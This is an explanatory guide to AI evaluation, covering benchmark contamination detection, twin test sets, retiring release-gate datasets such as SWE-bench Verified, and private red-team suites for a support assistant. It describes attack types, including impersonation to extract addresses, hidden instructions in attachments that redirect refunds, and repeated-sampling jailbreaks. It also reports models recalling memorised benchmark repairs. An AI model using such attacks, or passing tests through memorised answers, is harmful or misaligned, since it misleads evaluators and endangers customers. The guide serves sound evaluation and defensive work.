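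Completion prompts require only access to the model. The tester gives the model the first half of a case, asks it to continue, and measures how closely the continuation matches the original. "Tracking says my parcel was delivered, but my" could continue in many ways, so it would be strong evidence if the model reproduced the original's details about the neighbour and the Thursday flight word for word. An exact match on a common sentence such as "Hello, I would like a refund for my order" would be no evidence. The check misses models that learned an answer but not the wording of the question, and models that their developers have trained not to recite text.

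### Writing a twin set

The company can measure the effect of a leak instead of looking for traces of it. It writes a twin set of new cases, as similar as possible to the old ones, and compares the assistant's scores on the two sets.

Suppose the assistant passes 86% of 500 old cases and 80% of 500 new ones. The standard error of the 6-point gap is

√(0.86 × 0.14 / 500 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 500) ≈ 0.024

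or about 2.4 points. The gap is about 2.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one this large, in either direction, about once in 90 comparisons. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 10.6 points. So the gap is probably real, but the new cases may simply be harder.

Testing a reference model that cannot have seen the old cases can separate these explanations. If the company wrote the old cases last year, it could use a model that finished training the year before. If this model passes 75% of both sets, the new cases seem no harder, and leakage is the likelier explanation. If it passes 75% of the old cases but 71% of the new ones, difficulty probably accounts for four of the six points, leaving an estimated two for leakage.

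This correction adds noise, because the reference model's scores vary by chance too. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the corrected gap would be about 3.7 points. But models tend to fail the same hard cases, which cancels some of the noise. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error is about 2.6 points, so a corrected gap of six points is still good evidence, but a gap of two points is not.

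The reference model should be good enough to pass a fair share of the cases, because a model that fails almost everything will score about the same on both sets even if one is much harder. An old model can also mislead because it lacks recent knowledge. If the new messages are about a product launched this spring, the old model will do badly on them, the new set will look harder than it is, and the company will underestimate the leak. Human agents who haven't seen either set make a useful second reference.

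The best-known twin set is GSM1k, which Scale AI made to check whether models had seen the school mathematics test GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how people wrote 2,108 new problems without AI. Other people solved them independently, and the researchers dropped problems on which the two answers disagreed. After a quality audit, they removed more problems so that the answers would match GSM8K's in size, which left 1,205.

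Three checks tested whether the new problems matched the old ones from GSM8K. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved on average about 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K's publication, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, did about equally well on both sets. Neither model is very good at mathematics, so the human results are better evidence.

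Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. With sets of this size, the standard error is about 1.6 points for a model that solves 80% of the problems, so chance can't explain the largest drops. Nearly all sizes and versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new set, while the most advanced models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops had real ability. For example, Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

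Zhang and colleagues also tested whether leaked questions explained the drops. Models that gave GSM8K's questions higher probabilities tended to lose more on the new set, but the correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8K problems and showed almost no drop. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it gave the questions fairly low probabilities. The researchers suspect that its synthetic training data contained the reasoning behind GSM8K's answers. Other models may have gained from practice on similar problems (training to the task) or from developers choosing the version that scored best (adaptive overfitting), so a twin-set gap can have causes other than contamination.

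A gap can also appear when nobody has gamed anything. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, gave five leading models the same 80 programming problems in Python, JavaScript and five deliberately strange languages, including one whose programs look like Shakespeare plays. The best models solved all the problems in Python and JavaScript but no more than about 11% in any of the strange languages. The models had seen vast amounts of Python and very little of the strange languages. If the company's twin set contains more slang or longer messages than the old set, part of the gap will have a similar cause.

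### Using a new test every time

Once people start using a twin set, models can be trained on it, just as they can on the original. Scale AI therefore kept GSM1k private, though it promised to publish it by June 2025 at the latest. It also held back a few extra problems in case providers trained on the ones it sent to their models.

ArxivRollBench, from *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?*, replaces its test every six months. A program turns passages from new research papers into three kinds of question. A model has to put shuffled sentences in order, choose the sentences missing from a passage, or pick the passage that comes next. The researchers use each test once, then publish it and mark it as expired, so outsiders can check the results.

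The benchmark also calculates a "rugged score" for each matching pair of public and private tests, which is the gap between the two scores divided by their average. For the support assistant, with 86% and 80%, it would be 6/83, or about 0.07. But the public tests usually ask different kinds of questions from the private ones, so a model that is good at mathematics and bad at reordering sentences will get a high rugged score without having seen any test. The score is more useful for comparing models on the same tests than for measuring how much one model benefited from leaks.

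The new questions seem to measure something stable. When the researchers generated one of the tests 32 times from the same papers, a model's score had a standard deviation of less than one point. Rankings on the three kinds of question correlated with Chatbot Arena's rankings at 0.61 to 0.76.

For skills with clear right answers, a program can create unlimited new tests. Training with random or even wrong rewards had seemed to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models at mathematics, but mainly on public tests they had probably seen. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used a program to generate new arithmetic problems for a clean comparison and concluded that the earlier results might be unreliable.

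### Later training can hide a leak

A later stage of training can remove the traces that contamination detectors look for. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated models and tested ten detectors on them. They took half of the questions from six science and mathematics benchmarks and had an advanced model write worked answers. They then trained an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on these answers along with clean material. Finally, they trained it on only clean problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

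The table shows average results across the six benchmarks. The detection figures are AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen seen question above a randomly chosen unseen one. A detector that guesses at random would score 50%.

| Training | Benchmark score | Best detector (LiRA) | Simple probability detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers | 38.4% | not applicable | not applicable |
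| Clean and leaked answers | 47.2% | 89.1% | 75.5% |
| Clean answers, then clean reinforcement learning | 40.5% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Clean and leaked answers, then clean reinforcement learning | 45.6% | 80.1% | 61.3% |

Reinforcement learning made the leak harder to detect but did not remove its benefit. The contaminated model still scored about five points higher than a model given the same training without the leak. Wang and colleagues report a larger gap of 7.1 points, but they compare the contaminated model with a clean model that had no reinforcement learning. After a longer run of 156 training steps, the scores of several detectors fell to nearly 50%.

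The leak seems to have become harder to detect because of clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that stops any one example from changing the model too much. With clipping on, the model became almost as confident about unseen questions as about seen ones, which removed the difference that the detectors relied on. When the researchers switched clipping off, the simple detector lost only 2.2 points instead of 14.2. Simple forgetting does not explain the result, because more training on clean worked answers left the leak detectable.

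In a second experiment, the researchers trained four models that already reasoned well, using only leaked questions with worked reasoning. Average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points. LiRA, the best detector in the first experiment, reached only 52% to 66% depending on the model, and most of the other detectors stayed close to 50%. The models also became more confident about similar unseen questions, so some of the score gains may reflect practice at that type of question. All of these models were small by current standards, and two of the six benchmarks have only 30 questions each.

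Leaks can also happen during reinforcement learning itself. Detecting them requires another approach, because this stage rewards a model for reaching a right answer and does not teach it to reproduce a text. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, noticed that a model tends to settle on one way of solving a problem that has earned it rewards. Their method, Self-Critique, tests whether the model can leave that path:

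1. The model solves the problem, always choosing its most likely next word.
2. A program records the model's uncertainty at each word. The measure is entropy, −Σ p·log p, where p is the probability of each possible next word.
3. The model sees its own solution and has to produce a different one.
4. The program records the uncertainty again and compares the two sequences. It lowers the similarity score if the solutions differ in length.

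High similarity suggests that the model was trained on the problem during reinforcement learning. The method needs some word probabilities, but those for the three most likely words at each step were nearly enough.

Tao and colleagues tested Self-Critique on mathematics and logic problems, with half of each mathematics benchmark mixed into the reinforcement-learning data. It averaged an AUROC of 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another, while older detectors ranged from 0.42 to 0.59. This is progress, but 0.70 is too low to identify reliably which individual cases leaked. Suppose 75 of the company's 500 cases leaked, and the scores of leaked and clean cases form bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 10% of the clean cases would catch about 22 of the leaked ones and wrongly flag about 42 clean ones.

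Later work has found stronger signals. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) trains a model further to reconstruct a suspected text, which is easier if the model has seen it before. This method reached 85.9% on deliberately leaked competition problems. *LaRA* (2026) looks for traces in a model's internal layers. Both methods need the model's weights, which a company that rents a model from a provider doesn't have.

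*From Representation to Readout* (2026) reports other researchers' finding that leaks become easier to detect as reinforcement learning continues. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' results, because repeated rewards on a leaked problem strengthen its trace, while reinforcement learning on clean problems hides leaks from earlier stages.

### How much a leak can raise a score

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained tiny language models on the public test sets of HELM Lite, a group of ten benchmarks, to see how well a useless model could score. One with 69 million parameters scored 89.7% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on the public leaderboard, scored 80.9%. The tiny model scored below 3% on the nine tests it had not seen.

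The researchers then trained the same kind of model on nine of the tests. It beat the leaderboard's best score on all nine, with 98.0% on GSM8K and 93.5% on a harder mathematics test. It scored zero on the tenth, a multiple-choice test called OpenBookQA that it hadn't trained on. Random guessing would have earned about 25%, so the model apparently hadn't even learned the right answer format. One new test was enough to reveal this failure, which an average over all ten would have hidden.

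Most leaks have much smaller effects. In *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026), each programming task offered four possible values, and only a private list showed which was correct. A model that had not seen the list could only guess, with a 25% chance of success. Singh trained two copies of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so for every task one copy had seen the answer and the other had not. Seeing the answers raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points, even though each answer appeared 64 times in training. Singh also reduced the strength of this training, so the figures don't predict the effect of a real leak.

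When Singh reworded the tasks, the copies that had seen the answers kept an advantage of 3.2 to 10.3 points. A twin set that only rephrases the old cases would therefore miss most of a leak. Even properly new cases can miss part of it, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on paraphrased test items also improved results on other items from the same benchmark. When that happens, the gap between scores on the old and new cases understates the false gain.

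### Acting on the result

If a search of the training data finds leaked cases, the company should remove them from the test. Without the 75 copied tickets in the first example, the assistant passed only 340 of 425 cases. The 83% pass mark requires 353, so the company should not release the assistant.

A twin set or an order test can suggest a leak without identifying the leaked cases. The company should then stop counting the old set and judge the assistant on new cases. It shouldn't subtract the estimated six points from the old score, because the 80% on new cases is a direct measurement and the correction would only add noise. A leak also doesn't prove that the assistant is no good or that somebody cheated. Phi-2 could solve new problems, and every leak in the parcel example was an accident.

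A clean result justifies keeping the cases in the gate, but it should not make a pass count for more. The company should record which data and which model it checked, when, and the smallest leak the check would probably have found, because "no sign of contamination" means little if the check would probably have missed a leak of 100 cases. A search of the assistant's own training data that finds neither copies nor paraphrases is fairly reassuring. The company should not take the same reassurance from a clean membership test on the provider's model, especially after reinforcement learning, so it should rely instead on cases written after that model finished training.

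The result also goes out of date. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that the next web crawl can contaminate a benchmark that is clean today. The company should repeat the checks whenever it retrains the assistant or the provider changes the model, even if nobody has touched the gate set.

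## Taking heavily used datasets out of the gate

Even a well-guarded gate set becomes less reliable over time. Developers learn a little more about it from every release decision, a few cases leak, and changes in company policy make some of its standards wrong. The company therefore needs a rule for when to stop using a set, and new cases ready to replace it.

A set of cases goes through up to four stages. It starts in a sealed reserve that plays no part in release decisions. It then becomes the gate set, and after that a regression set, which developers may read and rerun. Finally, it becomes open development or training data. A case can skip a stage, as when a leaked gate case goes straight into the development set, but it can't go back, because nobody can make a developer forget it or prove that a model hasn't learned it.

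### The usage ledger and the triggers

A usage ledger records who ran which version on a set, when, and what the developers learned from the result. The access log shows who opened the cases, while the ledger shows how much of the feedback budget is left. Since all teams share one budget, they also share one ledger. The support company's first entries might look like this:

| Date | Who ran it | What they ran | What the developers learned |
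|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Operator | Candidate 1a on the gate set | Fail |
| 9 March | Operator | Candidate 1b on the gate set | Fail |
| 16 March | Operator | Candidate 1c on the gate set | Pass |
| 18 March | Operator | Candidate 1c on 100 new cases | Nothing |

Casual remarks about scores belong in the ledger too.

The company also writes down, before the first run, what will make it retire the set. It might choose these triggers:

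- The developers have received ten pass-or-fail answers.
- More than 50 cases have leaked, or nobody can tell how many.
- The released version does at least nine points worse on 100 new cases than on the gate set.
- Three releases in a row pass more than 95% of the cases.
- More than 25 of the 500 cases are faulty.

The nine-point threshold is large because, with only 100 new cases, the standard error of the gap is over four points. With a smaller threshold, you would retire good sets by chance.

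Some reasons for retiring a dataset don't show up in any count. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists seven, including tasks that no longer matter and assumptions that no longer hold. It recommends partial retirement for problems that the owner can repair, such as a limited leak, and full retirement when the task itself is out of date. It also explains that companies delay retirement because a new test interrupts the record of progress and casts doubt on earlier claims. A team that has just failed the gate wants the set retired and will find faults in it. Both motives are good reasons to set the retirement triggers early and leave the decision to somebody outside the team.

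The ceiling is the hardest trigger to define. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the standard error of that gap:

S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

By this measure, 29 of 60 language benchmarks had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7). That number depends on how the researchers calculate the standard error. They treat a test with n cases as if it had only √n, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate. For a set of 500 cases with top scores from 95% to 97%, this gives an index of 0.89, while using all 500 gives 0.07. This choice hardly changes the order of the benchmarks.

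Akhtar and colleagues also found that older and smaller benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and that hiding the test data made no clear difference. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence on hiding test data is weak. Saturation may mean that the models have really mastered the task, but a gate that every version passes no longer helps anyone decide what to release.

### Four releases of the support assistant

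Suppose the company starts with 700 cases, 500 in the gate set and 200 in the reserve. At each release it writes new cases, runs the released version on them to check for a gap, and adds them to the reserve without telling the developers the result.

| Release | Answers used | What happens | Cases leaving the gate | Cases written | Reserve afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 0 of 10 | The company seals the gate set | 0 | 700 | 200 |
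| 1 | 3 of 10 | An operator pastes 12 cases into a bug ticket | 12 | 100 | 288 |
| 2 | 7 of 10 | A recheck finds 15 faulty cases | 15 | 100 | 373 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | The budget runs out and the whole set retires | 500 | 127 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 of 10 | A new gate set is in use | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The leak and the faults stay below their triggers, so after the first two releases the company replaces only the affected cases with cases from the reserve. It rechecks all 500 cases, because checking only the failures would miss standards that are too easy, which inflate the score.

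After the third release, the company expands the reserve to 500 cases and makes it the new gate set. The released version had passed 421 of the old cases and passes 402 of the new ones. The 3.8-point drop is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be chance. Some drop was likely because the company had released this version because it did well on the old set. The first candidate for the fourth release fails, and the second passes 418 cases.

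At half an hour of staff time per case, the first 700 cases take 350 hours and the next 427 take about 214. The recheck, at five minutes a case, takes 42 hours. Excluding the first 700 cases, the work comes to about 64 hours per release.

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of an AI test being retired. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, gave models bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects and graded their fixes with tests the models could not see. Some of these tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had experts review 1,699 of the problems, with three experts per problem, and kept 500. It published them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and AI companies soon quoted their scores on it whenever they launched a model.

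By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in at least 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. One test, for example, imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the task didn't describe. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three. The remaining seven had other faults.

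OpenAI also looked for signs that models had memorised the answers. GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts, while a judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Each of the three reproduced the human repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 received a hint about a missing username and produced the exact repair, including a check for a missing password that was not in the hint. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

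Bad tests and contamination affected the scores in different ways. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. The best score was 80.9%, so progress had to slow even if no model had memorised anything. Flaws may be more common, since the audit skipped 362 tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", had earlier put the error rate at only 5% to 10%.

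Contamination helps to explain how GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the task didn't mention, and the model recalled it in its written reasoning from the software's later history. This knowledge would have helped much less on a fair test. The 6.2 points are only a rough guide to how much contamination inflated the score, because a model can sometimes guess a name that the task leaves out, and memory can also help with fair tasks. OpenAI gives no overall estimate.

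OpenAI's recommendation of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, lasted five months. The benchmark has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, and OpenAI had found much less memorisation in it. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

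The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones, or at least 56 by the agents' lower count. Some tests accepted incomplete repairs, but the engineers called this the main fault in only about 69 tasks, and the agents in about 30. The model must therefore have passed some tasks with other faults, by guessing unstated requirements or by remembering or finding the repair. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

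Nobody outside OpenAI can work out a model's score on the sound tasks alone, because the company did not publish its task-by-task verdicts from either audit. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail and a second score for any cleaner part of the test. The support company can do this easily, because its testers already have the list of faulty cases.

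Sina's *双标?!* ("Double standards?!", 2026) reported accusations that OpenAI had rejected Pro because xAI's Grok 4.5 had just overtaken OpenAI on it. The engineers' findings are good evidence whatever OpenAI's motive, but publishing a retirement rule in advance would have made the accusations much less plausible.

### Comparing scores from different tests

Running the previous release on the new test answers the main objection to changing a test, which is that old and new scores can't be compared. The support assistant's third release passed 84.2% of the old set and its fourth passed 83.6% of the new set, which looks like a slight decline. But on the new set, the third release passed 402 cases and the fourth passed 418, an improvement of 3.2 percentage points.

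Running old and new versions side by side this way costs very little. As *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out, models can answer every question in a benchmark, whereas researchers can rarely get people to do so. But the company must keep the old version working, which may be impossible if the provider withdraws the underlying model.

School tests usually rely on anchor cases, which are questions that appear in both the old and new tests. TIMSS is an international study of school mathematics and science that runs every four years. *Implementing the TIMSS 2019 Scaling Methodology* (TIMSS & PIRLS) describes a test with six new blocks of questions and eight from 2015, three of which had also appeared in 2011. If pupils do better on the repeated questions, they have probably improved. If they do as well as before on those but worse on the new ones, the new questions are probably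 harder. The organisers keep the repeated questions confidential between tests (TIMSS, 2024).

According to TIMSS & PIRLS, about half of the participating countries moved their tests from paper to computers in 2019. They also gave the old questions on paper to a sample of schools to link the two formats. AI tests need similar care when the software around them changes. When Epoch AI upgraded its tools and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly on the same tasks. Epoch AI gave the test a new version number and reran the most important models.

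Without such links, the older and newer scores in a public record can't be compared. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) gives the example of Hugging Face's leaderboard, whose first and second versions have no common scale. It suggests linking them through Big Bench, a test that partly appears in both.

The company should use anchor cases to compare sets but leave them out of the release score. A score from a hundred anchors has a standard error of about four points, and anchors are the most likely cases to have leaked because they have been in use longest. If the developers have overfitted to the anchors, the assistant will do better on them than on the new cases. The new cases will then look harder than they are, and the company may lower the pass mark to compensate.

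Linking scores over many years is harder. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fits a line between the old and new scores of systems that took both tests:

g(new) = α + β·g(old) + error

Here g puts the scores on a suitable scale, such as a logarithm. If β is 1, the new test is harder or easier by the same amount for every system. Otherwise the difference depends on how good the system is. Costa applied this to METR's measure of the length of task that AI models can complete half the time. For seven models measured on two versions of it, β was about 1.2, so a doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Seven models are enough to reliably detect a β that differs from 1 by about 25%, but detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models. A release gate seldom needs this, since it mostly compares a candidate with the version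 customers already have.

### Exposure control

Educational testers also try to make questions last longer. A computerised adaptive test picks each question to suit the test-taker's ability, estimated from their answers so far, and a simple selection program will keep picking the same few informative questions. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) describes the risk that people memorise and share these questions. Exposure control limits how often each question appears. In the Sympson-Hetter method, which *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024) explains, a selected question must pass a random filter before the test-taker sees it, and overused questions pass less often.

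*S2A3* (Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this to the Duolingo English Test. The chance of choosing a question is proportional to w·r^β, where r is how informative the question would be and w is a weight that the program lowers for overused questions. If every w is 1 and β is 0, all questions are equally likely. A larger β favours more informative questions. According to the paper, high-stakes exams commonly limit any one question to about 20% of tests.

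The support company could copy this by writing 2,500 cases and drawing a random 500 for each submission. The developers would find it harder to fit their assistant to any particular 500. But after five submissions, about 1,680 different cases would have gone to the model's provider, compared with 500 from a fixed set. Developers could also resubmit an unchanged assistant until it got a lucky draw, whereas its score on a fixed set would stay about the same. Since 2,500 cases would take 1,250 hours to write, a small company does better with a fixed set and a strict feedback budget.

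### Renewal on a schedule

Some benchmarks replace their questions on a schedule, without waiting for evidence of overuse. *LiveBench* (2024), which covers subjects such as mathematics, coding and language, aims to replace a sixth of its 1,000 questions every month and publishes the new ones a month later. Its researchers rerun at most 50 models on about 200 questions each month. For many of the tasks, programs can generate new questions from recent material such as research papers, which keeps the cost down.

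The rankings barely changed after either of the first two updates, with rank correlations above 0.997. But the first update only added 90 questions, and the second replaced 132 out of 1,000, so most of the test stayed the same. This is weak evidence of what happens after a full replacement, which takes about six months.

*LiveBench* replaces its oldest and easiest tasks first. This keeps a public ranking useful as models improve, but it would make a release gate with a fixed pass mark unreliable. If the support company kept removing easy cases, the same assistant would score lower each time, and the set would stop resembling what customers ask. The company should replace easy cases with others from the same mix of live messages, even if many are also easy.

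Retiring datasets on a schedule is harder to manipulate than deciding based on evidence, and it removes leaked cases that nobody has noticed, but it also discards sound ones. Waiting for evidence discards fewer sound cases but can take too long. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified 18 months after publishing it, when models had already memorised some of the answers. The support company's ten-answer budget works like a schedule based on use. A latest retirement date, such as a year after the first run, would also cover a set that the company rarely uses but that may have leaked.

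### What retired sets are still good for

A retired gate set makes a good regression set. Developers have seen its cases, so passing them proves little, but a failure is still worth investigating if the assistant used to pass that case. The third release passed 421 of the old cases, some of them by luck, so the testers run it on those cases several more times and keep the ones it passes every time. If 380 remain and a later version fails 15 of them, something has probably broken, and the developers can read those 15 conversations to find out what. The cases that the third release failed can go into the development set.

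Tessl's summary of Anthropic's advice describes a similar process, in which tests of new abilities "graduate" to the regression set once models pass most of them. Teams can also add regression tests directly, and Anthropic recommends writing and keeping one after every incident with a live system. A support company that once refunded the wrong customer should check for that mistake before every release, even if its developers know the case well.

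Regression cases need upkeep as well. If the company extends its refund period from 14 days to 30, an assistant that follows the new policy will fail some old cases until somebody updates the standards. Training on the cases comes last, because a pass after that no longer shows that an old ability still works.

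## Private red-team suites

If one message in 10,000 leads the support assistant to reveal a customer's address, a random gate set of 500 cases has about a 5% chance of including such a message. Testers therefore write messages meant to make the assistant fail, a practice called red-teaming, and keep them in a private suite.

The pass rate on a private red-team suite depends on who wrote the attacks. An experienced fraud investigator might write 100 attacks and break the assistant with 40 of them, while a new colleague might break it with only five. Neither result measures how often the assistant fails with real customers, which the company can estimate only from records of real use.

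An attack's measured success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss an earlier study in which a new jailbreak (a way of getting a model to break its own rules) worked on 89% of harmful requests and an established one on 31%. The new method got 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising one, while the established method got only one reply. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had reached 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge.

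Changing the judge can affect the results just as much. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, describes two separate tests in which Meta gave Muse Spark and three competing models the same 600 requests for help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.4 complied with 5.8% of the requests in one test and 0.8% in the other. Meta attributes such differences mainly to the use of different AI judges.

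### What goes into a suite

For each attack, the testers should record the harm it could cause, the type of attack, the action that would count as a failure, the severity and the grading rule. The support company's suite might include these:

| Harm | Type of attack | Target action | Severity | Grading rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger learns a customer's address | Pretending to be a relative | The reply contains any part of the address | Critical | A program searches the reply for the address |
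| A refund goes to the wrong person | Instructions hidden in an attached document | The refund tool pays an account that is not on file | Critical | A program checks the test copy of the records |
| The company loses money | Pressure over a long conversation | The assistant promises a discount above 10% | Serious | An AI grader decides and a person checks every failure |
| A customer feels insulted | Provocation | The reply mocks the customer | Minor | Two people decide independently |

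The target action should be precise enough for two graders to agree on whether it happened. Meta's first AI judge scored replies for how much harmful help they gave, but up to 30% of the replies with the highest scores were not real failures, and some of those did not answer the question. Meta added a second AI judge with a checklist for each request, and counted a jailbreak as successful only if both scores were high.

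The attacks also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues looked through a published set of 160 "harmful" requests and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The benchmark counted an answer to this request as a successful attack, even though answering it doesn't make a model unsafe.

An assistant that refuses every request would pass a suite made up only of attacks. The testers should therefore pair each attack with a harmless counterpart, such as a request from a customer who wants her own address and can prove who she is. In Meta's results for the default mode of the Meta AI app, for example, extra safeguards and product instructions around Muse Spark cut compliance with malicious cyber requests from 1.5% to 0.2%, but also raised the refusal rate for harmless ones from 11.0% to 30.3%.

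### How patching hides a weakness

Suppose a man claiming to be a customer's husband asks where her parcel is going, and the assistant tells him. The quickest fix is to add "Never give an address to a customer's husband" to the assistant's prompt. The attack and 20 rewordings of it now fail, but the assistant still gives the address to the customer's sister the first time she asks.

To prevent this, the testers split the suite into an open set, which the developers may read and use for repairs, and a sealed set, which counts at the gate. The sealed set should contain new examples of the attack types in the open set, as well as whole types that the open set lacks. For instance, if the open set covers impersonation and pressure, the testers could keep all the attacks that use hidden instructions for the sealed set. They should not announce which types they have held back.

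The testers should also spend a few days attacking each release candidate directly, because a new version can have weaknesses that nobody thought of when writing the suite. A new refund tool, for example, makes new kinds of fraud possible. After showing the developers an attack from the sealed set, the testers move it to the regression set and write a replacement.

The gap between the open and sealed results shows how much of a repair was patching. The operators run both the old version and the repaired one on the full suite, and keep the sealed results from the developers:

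| Attacks | Old version resisted | Repaired version resisted | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open set (200) | 150 (75%) | 196 (98%) | 23 points |
| Sealed set, familiar types (200) | 148 (74%) | 168 (84%) | 10 points |
| Sealed set, held-back types (100) | 72 (72%) | 73 (73%) | 1 point |

Ten of the 23 points carried over to new attacks of the same types, so the other 13 probably came from patching particular attacks. The repairs made almost no difference to the attack types that were held back. The old version did about equally well on all three groups of attacks, so differences in difficulty can't explain much of the gap.

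Before the Meta AI app's release, outside testers from HandshakeAI attacked it by hand. They made 58 attempts, which lasted 1.62 hours on average, and nine succeeded. After Meta repaired the system, the testers retried 34 lines of attack that had worked on earlier versions. They rewrote the prompts and changed tactics as they went, but only two attempts succeeded.

This is better evidence than replaying the old prompts would have been, since a patch that only blocked one wording would probably have failed. The sample is still small, and the 95% confidence interval for two successes in 34 is about 1% to 20%. All 34 lines of attack had also worked before, so the result is closer to the second row of the table than the third.

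### Gate rules by severity

The company should set a separate rule for each level of severity, because a single pass mark for the whole suite would let polite replies make up for leaked addresses. One critical failure could block the release. For serious failures, the company might allow two in 100 attempts of each type, and it could report minor ones to the release approvers. *Proprietary Problems* (2026), from Cisco, which sells AI security products, recommends publishing the success rate for each family of attacks at every release and holding back models that get worse on the top three attack procedures and content types. It also recommends manual review of any model whose results differ by more than 15 points between test regimes.

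Even a perfect result leaves some risk. Suppose the testers make 300 independent attempts to get an address by pretending to be a relative, and all of them fail. If each attempt really has a chance p of success, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^300. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. A determined fraudster can try more than once, though. The table shows the highest rate that is still plausible after a perfect result, and what it would mean for somebody who tries 100 times.

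| Attempts without a failure | True rate could be as high as | Chance that 100 tries succeed at least once at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The limit applies only to the kind of attempt the testers made. If they spread the 300 attempts evenly over ten types of attack, the limit for each type is 9.5%, because each had only 30 attempts. Repeating the same attacks doesn't help much. If testers run 30 attacks ten times each, and some attacks are much stronger than others, the effective sample size is closer to 30 than 300. A grader that misses one failure in five raises the limit from 1.0% to about 1.2%.

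A rule that allows no failures also rejects some good versions. An assistant that fails only one attempt in 1,000 has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 attempts. Rejecting some good versions is reasonable for critical harms, because each failure reveals a real weakness.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Real attackers read the reply and change their approach, which a list of prepared messages can't do. Meta measured the difference by testing 202 harmful requests in five stages, with only the requests that had failed so far moving to the next stage. In the first four stages, it sent single messages, starting with the plain requests and then adding known jailbreaks, simple human strategies, and long, elaborate strategies. In the fifth, an AI attacker held conversations of up to five turns and learned from its failed attempts.

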